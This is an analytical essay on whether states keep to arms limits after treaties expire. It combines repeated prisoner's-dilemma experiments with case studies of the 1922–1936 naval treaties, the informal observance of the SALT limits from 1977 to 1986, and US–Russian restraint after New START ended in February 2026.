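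|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3 | 57.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0 | 45.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7 | 88.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

Almost nobody cooperated in the last round, much as backward induction predicts, but its prediction for the first round was badly wrong. With easy payoffs and eight rounds, nearly nine in ten experienced players began by cooperating. For the games in the two middle rows, Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that made the required confidence the same, although one game was twice as long. If people cooperated in longer games because they found it hard to reason back through so many rounds, the eight-round game should have produced more first-round cooperation, but the difference was not statistically significant. What players stood to gain from cooperating, and to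 lose if their partner didn't, seems to have mattered more than the number of rounds.

The experiment also explains the earlier conflict. Beginners switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, but with practice they settled on cooperating up to a certain round and defecting from then on. This made early cooperation more common. Players also learned to defect just before they expected their partners to, so cooperation unraveled, but slowly. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs that got past the first round, the most common point of breakdown moved about one round earlier for every ten games. When Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 games using each student's estimated way of learning, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent in the easy eight-round game but soon fell below 10 percent in the other three versions.

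Evidence on the reputation theory is mixed. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested it directly and judged that it predicted play well. But when Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative players from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only slightly faster. Players do seem to recognise that the end is coming. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked participants what they expected their partners to do. Their expectations were generally accurate and differed between games with and without a known last round.

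The players were students playing for between about $12 and $35 each, and they saw every move their partner made, which governments don't. In one respect, laboratory conditions were harder on cooperation than diplomacy is, because the players' relationship actually ended with the last round. Cooperation unravelled through experience of many endings in quick succession, whereas a foreign ministry may see one major arms treaty expire in a generation.

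### The naval treaties of 1922–1936

The limits on battleships between the world wars seem to fit the backward induction argument, since the treaty had a final date and an arms race followed it. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington naval treaty on 6 February 1922. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the Americans and the British 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The parties could build new capital ships only as replacements, and none of these could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

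The powers also had to scrap ships they already owned or were building. They had to make those due for immediate disposal unfit for fighting within six months of the treaty taking effect, and sink them, break them up or convert them into targets within eighteen months. This part of the bargain differs from a repeated game, in which each side can start afresh every year, because a navy that has broken up a battleship doesn't get it back when the treaty ends.

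On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice under Article XXIII that it intended to terminate the treaty, which would "cease to be in force after the 31st December, 1936", according to the note printed in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935). The treaty would have continued if no party had given notice. Nobody in 1922 knew that 1936 would be its last year, so strict backward induction applies only to the two years after the notice.

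In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. In his account, the disagreement was that Japan wanted equal armaments, while the United States wanted what he called equality of security, with each navy in proportion to its country's defensive needs. Under the Washington ratio, Japan had 60 percent of the American tonnage. The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported great rejoicing over the decision to end the treaty, with senior naval officers sending the news by wireless to every squadron and base. Japan still professed to want a new treaty, but *Full Security*, another press report of the time, quotes an official statement that it should rest on the Japanese proposals.

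The powers met in London from 9 December 1935 to 26 March 1936, according to the Office of the Historian's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. Japan walked out, but the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March. Its preamble, in the New Zealand government's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), gives the approaching expiry of the older treaties as a reason for making it. The new treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship and lowered the gun limit from 16 inches to 14, but it dropped the national totals, so it did not limit how many battleships a country could build. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), Davis, who had led the American delegation, regretted that the treaty did nothing to reduce total tonnage and that Japan and Italy had not signed.

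The negotiators had included an escalator clause that would return the gun limit to 16 inches if Japan or Italy still refused to sign after 1 April 1937. Japan also refused to accept the gun limit separately or to exchange information about the ships it was building, according to the contents of the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941*. The gun limit rose under the clause. Navy General Board, a naval history site, notes that the treaty had no similar clause for the size of ships, and that the later increase from 35,000 to 45,000 tons took further diplomacy. The remaining parties had made their restraint depend on what outsiders did, and they loosened it in stages.

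Expiry clearly affected when countries built. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so, and gave them 14-inch guns as the new treaty required. Later that year Japan laid down the *Yamato*, which was far above the old tonnage limit and carried guns larger than 16 inches. The United States used the escalator clause to put 16-inch guns on its new battleships. But the 1930 London treaty had made the three largest navies postpone replacing their old battleships until after 1936, so some of this construction would have happened anyway. Japan had also known the end date for two years, yet it waited for the treaty to expire before it began its giant battleships. That looks more like the students who cooperated until near the end than like unravelling from the start.

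The end date alone does not explain why cooperation broke down, because all five powers faced the same date and four of them accepted new limits. Britain, the United States and France agreed on the limits, and Italy joined them on 2 December 1938, according to the treaty record of the UK Parliament. Japan had changed its mind about what the limits were worth. Suppose it had come to value mutual restraint at the Washington ratio at only 0.5 points, less than the 1 point it expected from an open race. By the formula, cooperation would then require a discount factor of (5 − 0.5) / (5 − 1) = 1.125. A government that values next year's points less than this year's has a discount factor below 1, so removing the end date would not have helped.

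A second agreement from the same conference supports this reading. The five naval powers and four other countries signed the Nine Power Treaty on the same day as the naval treaty. It bound them to respect China's independence and had no end date. Japan broke it by occupying Manchuria in 1931, three years before giving notice on the naval limits, but kept to the battleship limits until they expired. An American diplomatic telegram about the notice, in the records of the Office of the Historian, argued against condemning Japan for using a legal right and said that its illegal act had been violating the Nine Power Treaty.

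The end date still made Japan's exit easier. Japan could leave lawfully and on schedule while professing goodwill, and *Naval Treaty*, a press report of January 1935, quotes *The Times* of London complaining that Japanese diplomacy had made the act look like a mere formality. Officers who resented the ratio also had a deadline to organise around. Under an indefinite treaty, they would have had to persuade their government to break its word or to leave without such a convenient occasion. That might have delayed the decision, though Manchuria suggests not for long. Changed aims seem to have been the main cause of the breakdown, while the end date affected its timing and made it diplomatically easier. Expiry had much less effect where both sides still saw some use in restraint. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union went on observing the SALT limits for years after they had run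 out.

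## Reciprocal restraint after expiry: the SALT limits, 1977–1986

For almost nine years, the United States and the Soviet Union treated numbers from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as limits on their long-range nuclear weapons, although for most of that time no law required them to. The Interim Agreement of 1972 expired in 1977, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 never entered into force. Each government said it would keep to the limits as long as the other did. President Reagan ended the American policy in May 1986.

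### The Interim Agreement of 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972, together with the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against ballistic missiles. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, the Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. It also capped launchers on submarines, allowing the United States to go from 656 to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950 if they retired one older launcher for each one they added.

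These terms left the Soviet Union well ahead in launchers. At a closed hearing in November 1977, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), Senator Dick Clark gave the totals as 1,710 for the United States and 2,347 for the Soviet Union. Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator, said the United States could accept the gap in 1972 because the agreement left out bombers and the country had a large lead in warheads. He thought the unequal numbers were an unsatisfactory basis for the future.

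The SALT limits were meant to be temporary. The agreement's text, in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America*, set a term of five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner, and required the two sides to keep negotiating. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (2021) calls it essentially a holding action. The United States had warned in 1972 that if five years passed without a fuller agreement, it might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. A government that valued the ABM Treaty therefore had a reason to keep the offensive limits in place after they expired.

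### Two statements instead of an extension

By the summer of 1977 SALT II was not ready, and the Interim Agreement was weeks from expiring. On 18 August the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Telegram From the Department of State to the White House* (Vance, 1977) records that they agreed that the limits should continue and that the best method would be informal parallel statements or an exchange of letters. On 23 September the United States announced that it would keep honouring the agreement while the SALT II talks continued, provided that the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union made a similar announcement two days later, and the agreement expired on 3 October.

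*Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer*, written in May 1986 by two members of Reagan's National Security Council staff, explains that the two governments deliberately avoided identical wording so that nobody could mistake their statements for a legally binding agreement. If both had published the same text, a lawyer could have argued that they had signed a new treaty. Instead, each announced its own policy in its own words, on a different date.

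American politics probably made this form attractive. When Congress endorsed the Interim Agreement in 1972, it asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. A binding extension would have renewed the unequal numbers Congress had complained about and raised the question of whether Congress had to approve it. Senator Clifford Case recalled at the November hearing that he and Warnke had disagreed somewhat about this, though Warnke said he had seen no reason why Congress should not act.

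The statements kept the old limits but made them much easier to abandon. Under the Interim Agreement, a government that wanted to leave had to give six months' notice and claim that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. After October 1977, it only had to announce a change of policy. The fixed end date was also gone, and the American promise was now to last until the SALT II negotiations ended.

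After 1977, the restraint rested partly on a new political commitment that had replaced the expired agreement. This commitment was workable only because the two governments had already settled, between 1972 and 1974, what counted as a launcher, which submarines were modern and how to dismantle a silo. Each could therefore refer to an existing text in a sentence or two.

An earlier episode shows how unilateral statements can fail. In 1972 the two delegations could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the Americans announced that they would count any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one. The Soviet delegation openly disagreed. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a missile large enough to alarm Washington, and the Carter administration later conceded that this had not violated the agreement. In 1972 the Americans had tried to define Soviet obligations,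 whereas in 1977 each government spoke about its own conduct, on terms that both had already accepted.

### SALT II, a treaty that never took effect

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty was to run until the end of 1985 and set the same ceilings for both countries. The main ceiling was 2,400 delivery vehicles, meaning launchers for land-based and submarine-launched missiles plus heavy bombers. According to Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*, the draft lowered this to 2,250 during the treaty's term. A second ceiling of 1,320 covered missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target. It also covered bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles, as Carter and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had agreed in the talks recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

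The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the SALT II treaty. The Senate never approved it. According to the summary *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, signing still obliged each country to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it made clear that it would not become a party. Carter went further in 1980 and said that the United States would comply with the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement.

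Reagan had denounced SALT II as "fatally flawed" in his 1980 campaign. In 1981 his administration told the Soviet Union that it did not intend to ratify the treaty, which ended the limited legal duty created by signing it. Yet in May 1982 he promised not to undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Linhard and Kraemer confirm that this promise also covered the Interim Agreement, whose status had been unclear since the SALT II talks ended. The United States was now observing an expired agreement and an unratified treaty with no legal obligation to observe either.

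Reagan could consistently criticize SALT II and still observe it. He objected to it as a long-term settlement, but once it existed, the practical choice was between keeping its limits and having none. In June 1985 he decided that mutual restraint was still in the American interest, but he made it conditional on the Soviet Union actively pursuing arms reductions in the Geneva talks then under way.

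SALT II had never been in force, so its end date of 31 December 1985 had no legal meaning, but critics used it to press for a change in policy. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* urged Reagan not to extend American compliance unconditionally, but to reserve the right to answer Soviet violations in proportion, for example with more Minuteman missiles or B-1B bombers. On 23 December the White House spokesman, Larry Speakes, announced that the policy would stay in place "until we say differently", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*.

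### What satellites could see

Each side monitored the other through what the agreements called national technical means, chiefly satellites, rather than inspectors at the other's bases. The Interim Agreement prohibited interfering with these means or deliberately hiding things from them. This kind of checking could easily continue after expiry because satellites, unlike New START's inspectors, could observe a base without the other government's permission.

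The ABM Treaty also helped, because it remained in force after October 1977. It had its own ban on interfering with the satellites that monitored compliance, so a Soviet attempt to blind American satellites would still have been illegal. It also provided for the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could continue to raise complaints about SALT. Two years after the Interim Agreement expired, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1979) held a hearing on compliance with it and on the commission's work.

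Some of the complaints were minor. In early 1977 the Americans noticed a large net over a missile launcher at a Soviet test range and argued that it could hide a forbidden increase in the size of the silo. The Soviet side answered that the agreement didn't apply, but later took the net down. The Soviet Union complained about the prefabricated shelters, each covering about 2,700 square feet, that American crews put over Minuteman silos in bad weather. The United States maintained that the shelters were legitimate, but then cut their size by almost half. In both cases a government changed its conduct without admitting fault. Small adjustments like these allowed the limits to continue on trust and satellite photographs.

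Satellite images showed how many silos and submarines each side had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The negotiators of SALT II therefore agreed that if either side had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them, even if a particular one carried a single warhead. This rule overstated the number of multiple-warhead missiles, but neither side had to prove what was inside each silo.

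The Soviet Union made a concession so that the rule would work. Carter said it was hard to tell which launchers at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaisk, held multiple-warhead missiles. Gromyko thought the problem was contrived because, in his view, American satellites could easily tell the launchers apart. He still agreed to count every launcher at both sites as holding multiple-warhead missiles, a decision he called painful. When Carter then raised a similar difficulty about missile tests, Gromyko again doubted that the United States lacked the technology to resolve it.

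### Dismantling weapons to stay within the limits

A government that destroys working weapons to stay under a limit provides better evidence of restraint than one that only stops building them. Under the Interim Agreement's replacement rule, the Soviet Union had to dismantle old land-based launchers as its new missile submarines entered service. It was required to dismantle 51 launchers by early 1976, but acknowledged that it had not finished 41 of them on time. The United States demanded that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until the work was done. The Soviet Union agreed and finished the work by June.

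The replacement of old launchers continued after the agreement expired, according to the Carter administration's account of compliance, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published in 1978. American officials saw some minor departures from the agreed procedures but found that none of the old launchers could be quickly reused.

The United States faced a comparable choice at the end of 1985. A new submarine, the *Nevada*, was due to begin sea trials, and its Trident missiles would take the country over a SALT II limit. The Los Angeles Times reported that Reagan would have to either exceed the limit or dismantle existing weapons, such as two older submarines armed with Poseidon missiles.

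Retiring two Poseidon missile submarines, the *Jackson* and the *Greene*, may have been less of a sacrifice for an unratified treaty than it appears. In the May 1986 memorandum, Linhard and Kraemer wrote about the retirement as if it were settled, even though they were recommending that the United States stop observing both SALT agreements. If the administration was going to retire the submarines even without the limits, age and running costs must explain at least part of the decision.

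### How the policy ended

In 1984 and 1985 Reagan declared that the Soviet Union had violated its political commitment to observe SALT II. His December 1985 report to Congress listed nine alleged violations of various arms agreements. The SALT II charges included testing and deploying the SS-25 missile, and concealing the link between missiles and their launchers during tests. Reagan conceded that some of the nine had little military significance, but he feared they would become precedents.

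The charges under the Interim Agreement were narrower. Linhard and Kraemer listed one unambiguous violation, the use of remaining facilities at former missile sites. They also mentioned American concern about a submarine that the Soviet Union had converted to carry cruise missiles. Neither issue would have changed the nuclear balance much, but they gave the administration a reason to say that the bargain had not been mutual.

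On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that future decisions about American forces would depend on the Soviet threat and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure". He objected that the United States had never ratified SALT II, that the treaty would have expired by then even if ratified, and that the Soviet Union had violated it. The end date was part of his argument for dropping the treaty, though the United States had not dropped it when that date passed five months earlier.

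Reagan's announcement concentrated on SALT II, and his staff had to decide what to say if anyone asked about the Interim Agreement. Linhard and Kraemer prepared two possible answers. In the first, the United States would continue to observe the agreement for the time being, as long as the Soviet Union did. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the arms control agency, had long favoured separating the two agreements, and Linhard and Kraemer thought that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would probably be more comfortable with that too. In the second, the United States would drop both agreements. Linhard and Kraemer preferred this answer because they did not want to make the unequal numbers of 1972 permanent. The national security adviser, John Poindexter, approved their choice the same day and noted that the president agreed. This decision ended American observance of the Interim Agreement more than eight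 years after it had expired.

Reagan expected no appreciable growth in the number of American weapons. He said that, unless the threat changed significantly, the United States would not deploy more delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union. This policy was still a form of reciprocity, but it tied American forces to what the Soviet Union had rather than to the numerical limits in the SALT agreements.

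In November 1986 the United States deployed another bomber equipped with cruise missiles and exceeded the ceiling of 1,320. The Soviet government replied in December that it would keep to the limits for the time being, and its total number of launchers does not seem to have risen much in the following years.

### Reciprocity or existing plans

The simplest explanation for this record is that each side held back because the other did. In its statements of 1977, 1980, 1982 and 1985, the United States made its restraint conditional on Soviet restraint. Each government also had something to lose if the arrangement failed. Vance warned the senators that without an agreement the United States would have to counter a larger Soviet force at great cost. In the repeated-game formula, the chance of cooperation continuing past the end date was high because the two governments were already negotiating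 the next agreement.

But both governments might have behaved much the same without the limits. Senator Case recalled being told in 1972 that the Interim Agreement's limits were acceptable because the United States did not plan to build beyond them anyway, and Warnke confirmed it. Vance told the committee that under SALT II the United States would have to give up little except mothballed B-52 bombers. The Soviet Union had more to remove, but *Time* noted that Moscow could meet part of the reduction by scrapping ageing bombers and rockets.

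Based on the force numbers officials gave in 1977, the limits seem to have had quite different implications for the two countries. All figures combine missile launchers and heavy bombers, and the middle rows are calculated by subtraction.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Total in late 1977 | about 2,150 | about 2,500 |
| Position against a ceiling of 2,400 | 250 below | 100 above |
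| Position against a ceiling of 2,250 | 100 below | 250 above |
| American estimate for 1985 without SALT II | – | over 3,000 |

The United States could have added a hundred delivery vehicles and still met the lower figure for the overall ceiling. The Interim Agreement's submarine limit wasn't an immediate constraint in 1986 either. Linhard and Kraemer calculated that, if the navy retired no more Poseidon submarines after the *Jackson* and the *Greene*, it would not reach that limit until the middle of 1989. So the United States gave up very little for most of the period.

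The Soviet position looks more like real restraint. If the estimate for 1985 was right, SALT II's lower ceiling would have kept the Soviet Union at least 750 delivery vehicles below the level it would otherwise have reached. The estimate needs some caution because American intelligence agencies based it on Soviet programmes in development, past practice and the expected need for modernisation, and the officials who presented it wanted the Senate to support the treaty. Gromyko told Carter that accepting 2,250 instead of 2,400 was "somewhat painful", but negotiators usually say that about concessions. The delayed submarine trials of 1976 are stronger evidence because the Soviet Union held back weapons it had already built.

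This imbalance helps explain why the arrangement lasted. Washington was giving up little and believed it was getting a lot in return. As long as that was true, it tolerated a fair amount of Soviet misconduct. Reagan first accused the Soviet Union of violating SALT II in 1984 but kept to the limits for two more years, much longer than a strict tit-for-tat player would have.

By 1986 the limits increasingly constrained the United States. New Trident submarines and bombers with cruise missiles both counted towards ceilings on multiple-warhead weapons, where there was much less room than under the overall total. Accusations of Soviet violations were accumulating at the same time, so it is hard to say whether they or the growing constraint on US forces ended the policy. The accusations alone had not been enough to end it in June 1985. The constraint probably decided the matter, although an administration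 with a better opinion of Soviet compliance might have continued to accept it.

Soviet conduct after November 1986 doesn't fit strict reciprocity either, since a government that copied its rival would also have exceeded a ceiling. But one extra American bomber was a small provocation, and Reagan had said he would not deploy more delivery vehicles than the Soviet Union. The Geneva talks also offered the prospect of much larger American cuts than anything in SALT. A Soviet build-up would have risked those cuts for a few more launchers, so Moscow had good reason to stay within the old limits.

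## Restraint without inspection: New START since February 2026

When New START expired, the United States and Russia faced much the same choice as when the SALT limits expired in 1977, but under worse conditions. In 1977 both governments announced that they would keep to the expired limits, and satellites could count nearly everything those limits covered. In 2026 only Russia made such an announcement, and the most important limit applied to warheads, which satellites cannot see inside a missile.

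### What verification supplied

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the negotiators included unused launchers in the last figure so that neither country could expand its deployed force quickly.

The warhead limit was the hardest to check. SALT II had avoided the problem by counting missiles by type, but New START counted the warheads on each missile, so a missile with room for three warheads counted as one warhead if it carried only one. This suited the United States, which had put a single warhead on each of its 400 land-based missiles, but a closed silo looks the same from above however many warheads the missile inside carries. Each government therefore declared its figures, and the other could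 send inspectors to check them. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) puts the maximum at 18 inspections a year.

Verification ended in stages. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. The last totals the two governments exchanged described their forces on 1 September 2022 (Lewis, 2026, *The 700 Club*). In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation and said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. The next month a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States responded by withholding its own data.

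Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits. In its reports, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above them, but in the report for 2024 it judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a few warheads.

American officials reached that judgement without inspectors, using satellites and other intelligence, so national technical means can reveal something about warheads as well as launchers. But a judgement qualified by "probably" and "may have" is a poor substitute for a declared figure that an inspector can check at the base. An excess of ten or twenty warheads has no military importance, though it matters to a government whose promise of restraint depends on the other side's restraint.

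In the last totals exchanged, from September 2022, the United States had 659 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 540. Russia could have added 160 without exceeding the limit of 700, so that limit was not constraining it. The warhead limit seems to have been much tighter. Judging by the 2024 report, Russia stayed just below it for most of a year and perhaps exceeded it, so Russia would quite possibly have deployed more warheads without the limit.

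The United States had more room under the warhead limit. Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год*, a Russian summary of an unofficial estimate by FAS researchers, gives about 1,370 warheads on American ballistic missiles in February 2026 and another 300 at bomber bases. New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry, so the American total under the treaty's rules was a little over 1,400, roughly 140 below the limit.

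### An offer without a formal answer

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same and avoided steps that undermined the existing balance of deterrence, according to Interfax's *Прекращает действие ДСНВ* (2026). Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said that no talks were necessary because Washington only had to state that it would not exceed the limits for a year. The proposed arrangement was close to the method used in 1977 and included no verification.

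Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, applied the second condition to American strategic defences as well as offensive weapons. Russia could therefore have declared the bargain broken over a missile shield even if the United States never exceeded 1,550 deployed warheads.

In late 2009, the two countries held the opposite positions. With START I about to expire and its successor unfinished, the White House proposed a short political pledge not to build beyond the old limits. Lewis writes that Moscow refused partly because foreign inspectors could be admitted only under a ratified treaty. That objection no longer applied by 2025, because inspections had stopped.

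Trump told a reporter that Putin's proposal sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires", according to Vedomosti's *Каким будет мир без последнего договора* (2026). On 3 February Ryabkov said that the lack of an answer was also an answer. Two days later Trump called for a new treaty.

Sources disagree about whether this amounted to a rejection. Liang (2026) writes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the treaty expired without an American response to the offer, and the Russian foreign ministry said on 4 February that it had received no formal response. Kommersant reported in August that Washington had refused to hold a dialogue under current conditions. The first account seems more accurate about the offer itself. Trump turned down the old treaty, but he did not say what the United States would do with its forces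 in the meantime, which was what Putin had asked. Lewis thinks this silence offended the Russians more than a flat refusal would have. It also left Washington free to add warheads later without breaking a promise.

The United States and Russia may have had a private understanding. Axios reported on 5 February that their representatives, meeting in Abu Dhabi, had discussed observing the treaty informally for six months while they resumed negotiations. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, confirmed the discussions, but Liang found no American official who did. According to FAS, the Axios report also said that neither president had agreed to the arrangement. The "handshake deal" that Lewis and Stein mentioned on their podcast may therefore have been only a proposal. If there was a deal, its six months ended in August.

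On 11 February, Lavrov gave the clearest public statement of Russian policy. He told the lower house of parliament that the moratorium announced by Putin would continue, "but only as long as the United States does not exceed the aforementioned limits", as quoted in CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*. He added that Russia had reasons to believe the United States was in no hurry to abandon the limits.

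Putin offered to observe the limits until February 2027, but Lavrov said Russia would observe them for as long as the United States does. Because Lavrov described this as the same moratorium, it is unclear whether the end date still holds. The condition is also hard to apply. Russia has promised to monitor US numbers, but the United States no longer reports them to Russia, and Lavrov did not explain how Moscow would decide that the United States had exceeded the limits.

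### The first ten months

American officials began talking about expansion almost at once. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States had nuclear weapons in reserve which it could use "if directed by the president". Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52* reports that the Air Force command responsible for missiles and bombers said it was ready, if ordered, to put more warheads on its Minuteman III missiles and make all 76 of its B-52 bombers nuclear-capable again. Thirty of the B-52s could carry only conventional weapons because the Air Force had modified them to meet the treaty's limits. There was no decision to carry out either plan.

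Congress had already authorized the Air Force to restore the 30 bombers once New START ended, though it set no budget or timetable and did not require the change. A law of July 2025 also provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the Navy had disabled to comply with the treaty. The Navy could do this work only after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the expiry. That date is good evidence that New START had been restraining American plans, as an earlier treaty had held back Britain's battleships until January 1937.

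Yet by the summer even Russia was not accusing the United States of exceeding the limits. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on an American wish to use its reserve warheads. But he acknowledged that Washington had not officially announced an increase, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Позиция Вашингтона не позволила продлить СНВ-3* (2026). Gatilov had good reason to publicise an American build-up if Moscow had evidence of one, so his statement is some evidence against a large build-up. It is weaker evidence against small changes, which Russian intelligence could have missed.

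Official estimates published in 2026 do not show whether deployments have stayed within New START's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March that Russia had about 4,600 warheads and China more than 600, but these figures are total stockpiles. A country could move 300 warheads from storage to submarines without changing its total.

Diplomacy produced little. RIA Novosti's *Россия не видит предпосылок для диалога с США по вооружениям* (2026) reported that Ryabkov said on 20 October that Russia saw no basis for resuming arms control talks with the United States. On the same day, Peskov called the absence of a treaty "extremely dangerous" and said that talks should resume urgently, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The two statements are compatible if Moscow wanted negotiations but not on the terms then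 available. Trump told the broadcaster Newsmax that the United States was already discussing denuclearisation with both Russia and China, according to 24 Chasa's *САЩ обсъжда с Русия и Китай ядреното разоръжаване*.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint declaration reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It set no time frame, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, likewise found no specific reductions and no timetable for negotiations. The declaration's two sentences on nuclear weapons mention neither New START nor its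 limits. Lewis points out that the three countries, together with Britain and France, had said much the same in January 2022, and that only the promise of a dialogue was new.

### How fast each side could add warheads

Both countries have more warheads than they deploy, and many of their missiles could carry more than they do now. Adding warheads to existing missiles is called uploading. The table gives FAS's estimates of how many warheads each part of the two forces could add.

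| Force | Possible addition | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| American bombers | up to 800 weapons | days or weeks |
| American submarines | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | many months |
| American land-based missiles | up to 400 warheads | considerable; several years to refill 50 empty silos |
| Russian bombers | hundreds of weapons | relatively short |
| Russian land-based missiles | about 400 warheads | no estimate |
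| Russian submarines | 200–300 warheads | no estimate |

The times differ because the bombers' weapons are already in storage, many of them at the bomber bases, while submarines have to return to port, which they do in rotation, before crews can add warheads to their missiles. Each American submarine missile carries four or five warheads on average and could carry eight. FAS halves its theoretical maximum because filling every missile would leave captains able to fire only full loads, which would reduce the Navy's choice of targets. About half of the 400 American land-based missiles could carry three warheads instead of one, if the Air Force had the spare crews and time.

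Loading bombers is the quickest option, but a decision not to do it is the weakest evidence of the treaty's influence. New START counted a bomber as one warhead whatever it carried, so either side could have loaded its bombers fully while the treaty was in force. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1992, long before New START, and loading live weapons exposes them to accidents and terrorist attack. If the bombers were unloaded in the spring of 2026, as they had been for more than thirty years, New START was not the reason.

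The options that New START did restrict take months or years to carry out. Suppose Trump had secretly ordered a full upload on 6 February. By May a few submarines might have taken on extra warheads, but nearly all the land-based missiles would still have carried one each. To an outside observer, the force would have looked almost the same as if he had decided to keep every limit. Unchanged numbers in the first few months are therefore very weak evidence of either government's intentions.

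By December the absence of a build-up is slightly stronger evidence of restraint, at least for the American submarine force, because ten months is long enough to have made a noticeable start on one. But mainly the Navy would be able to see it, because a submarine with eight warheads on each missile looks the same as one with four, and the United States has no obligation to disclose which it has sent to sea. Refilling the 50 silos would be easier to detect. It would also raise the American total of deployed missiles and bombers from its 2022 level of 659 to 709, just over the old limit.

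The treaty itself caused some of this delay. To restore a nuclear role to the 30 modified B-52s, the Air Force must replace electrical and control systems that it removed or disabled, and the Navy must reverse its changes to the submarine tubes. Neither job would exist without New START, so any restraint that results from them counts as persistence, as it did for the paint company that had bought a solvent-recovery unit. But this restraint may not last long, since the Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to some B-52s would cost only $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*).

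### Does unverified restraint decay?

FAS expects restraint to weaken without verification, even if neither side wants a larger arsenal. Both countries planned how they would modernise their forces assuming that neither would exceed New START's levels. Without inspections and data exchanges, each has to estimate what the other has deployed. Military planners tend to prepare for the high end of that estimate, because underestimating an enemy is more dangerous than overestimating one. Their preparations then alarm the other side, which raises its own estimate.

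The upload figures show the scale of the uncertainty. Russia would have about 1,550 deployed warheads on the treaty's count if it kept to the old limit, and between 2,150 and 2,250 if it uploaded its land-based and submarine missiles as far as FAS thinks possible. An American planner who wanted to match the difference would have to upload land-based missiles as well as use the realistic submarine option. Russian planners who saw those preparations would then have the same problem with American forces.

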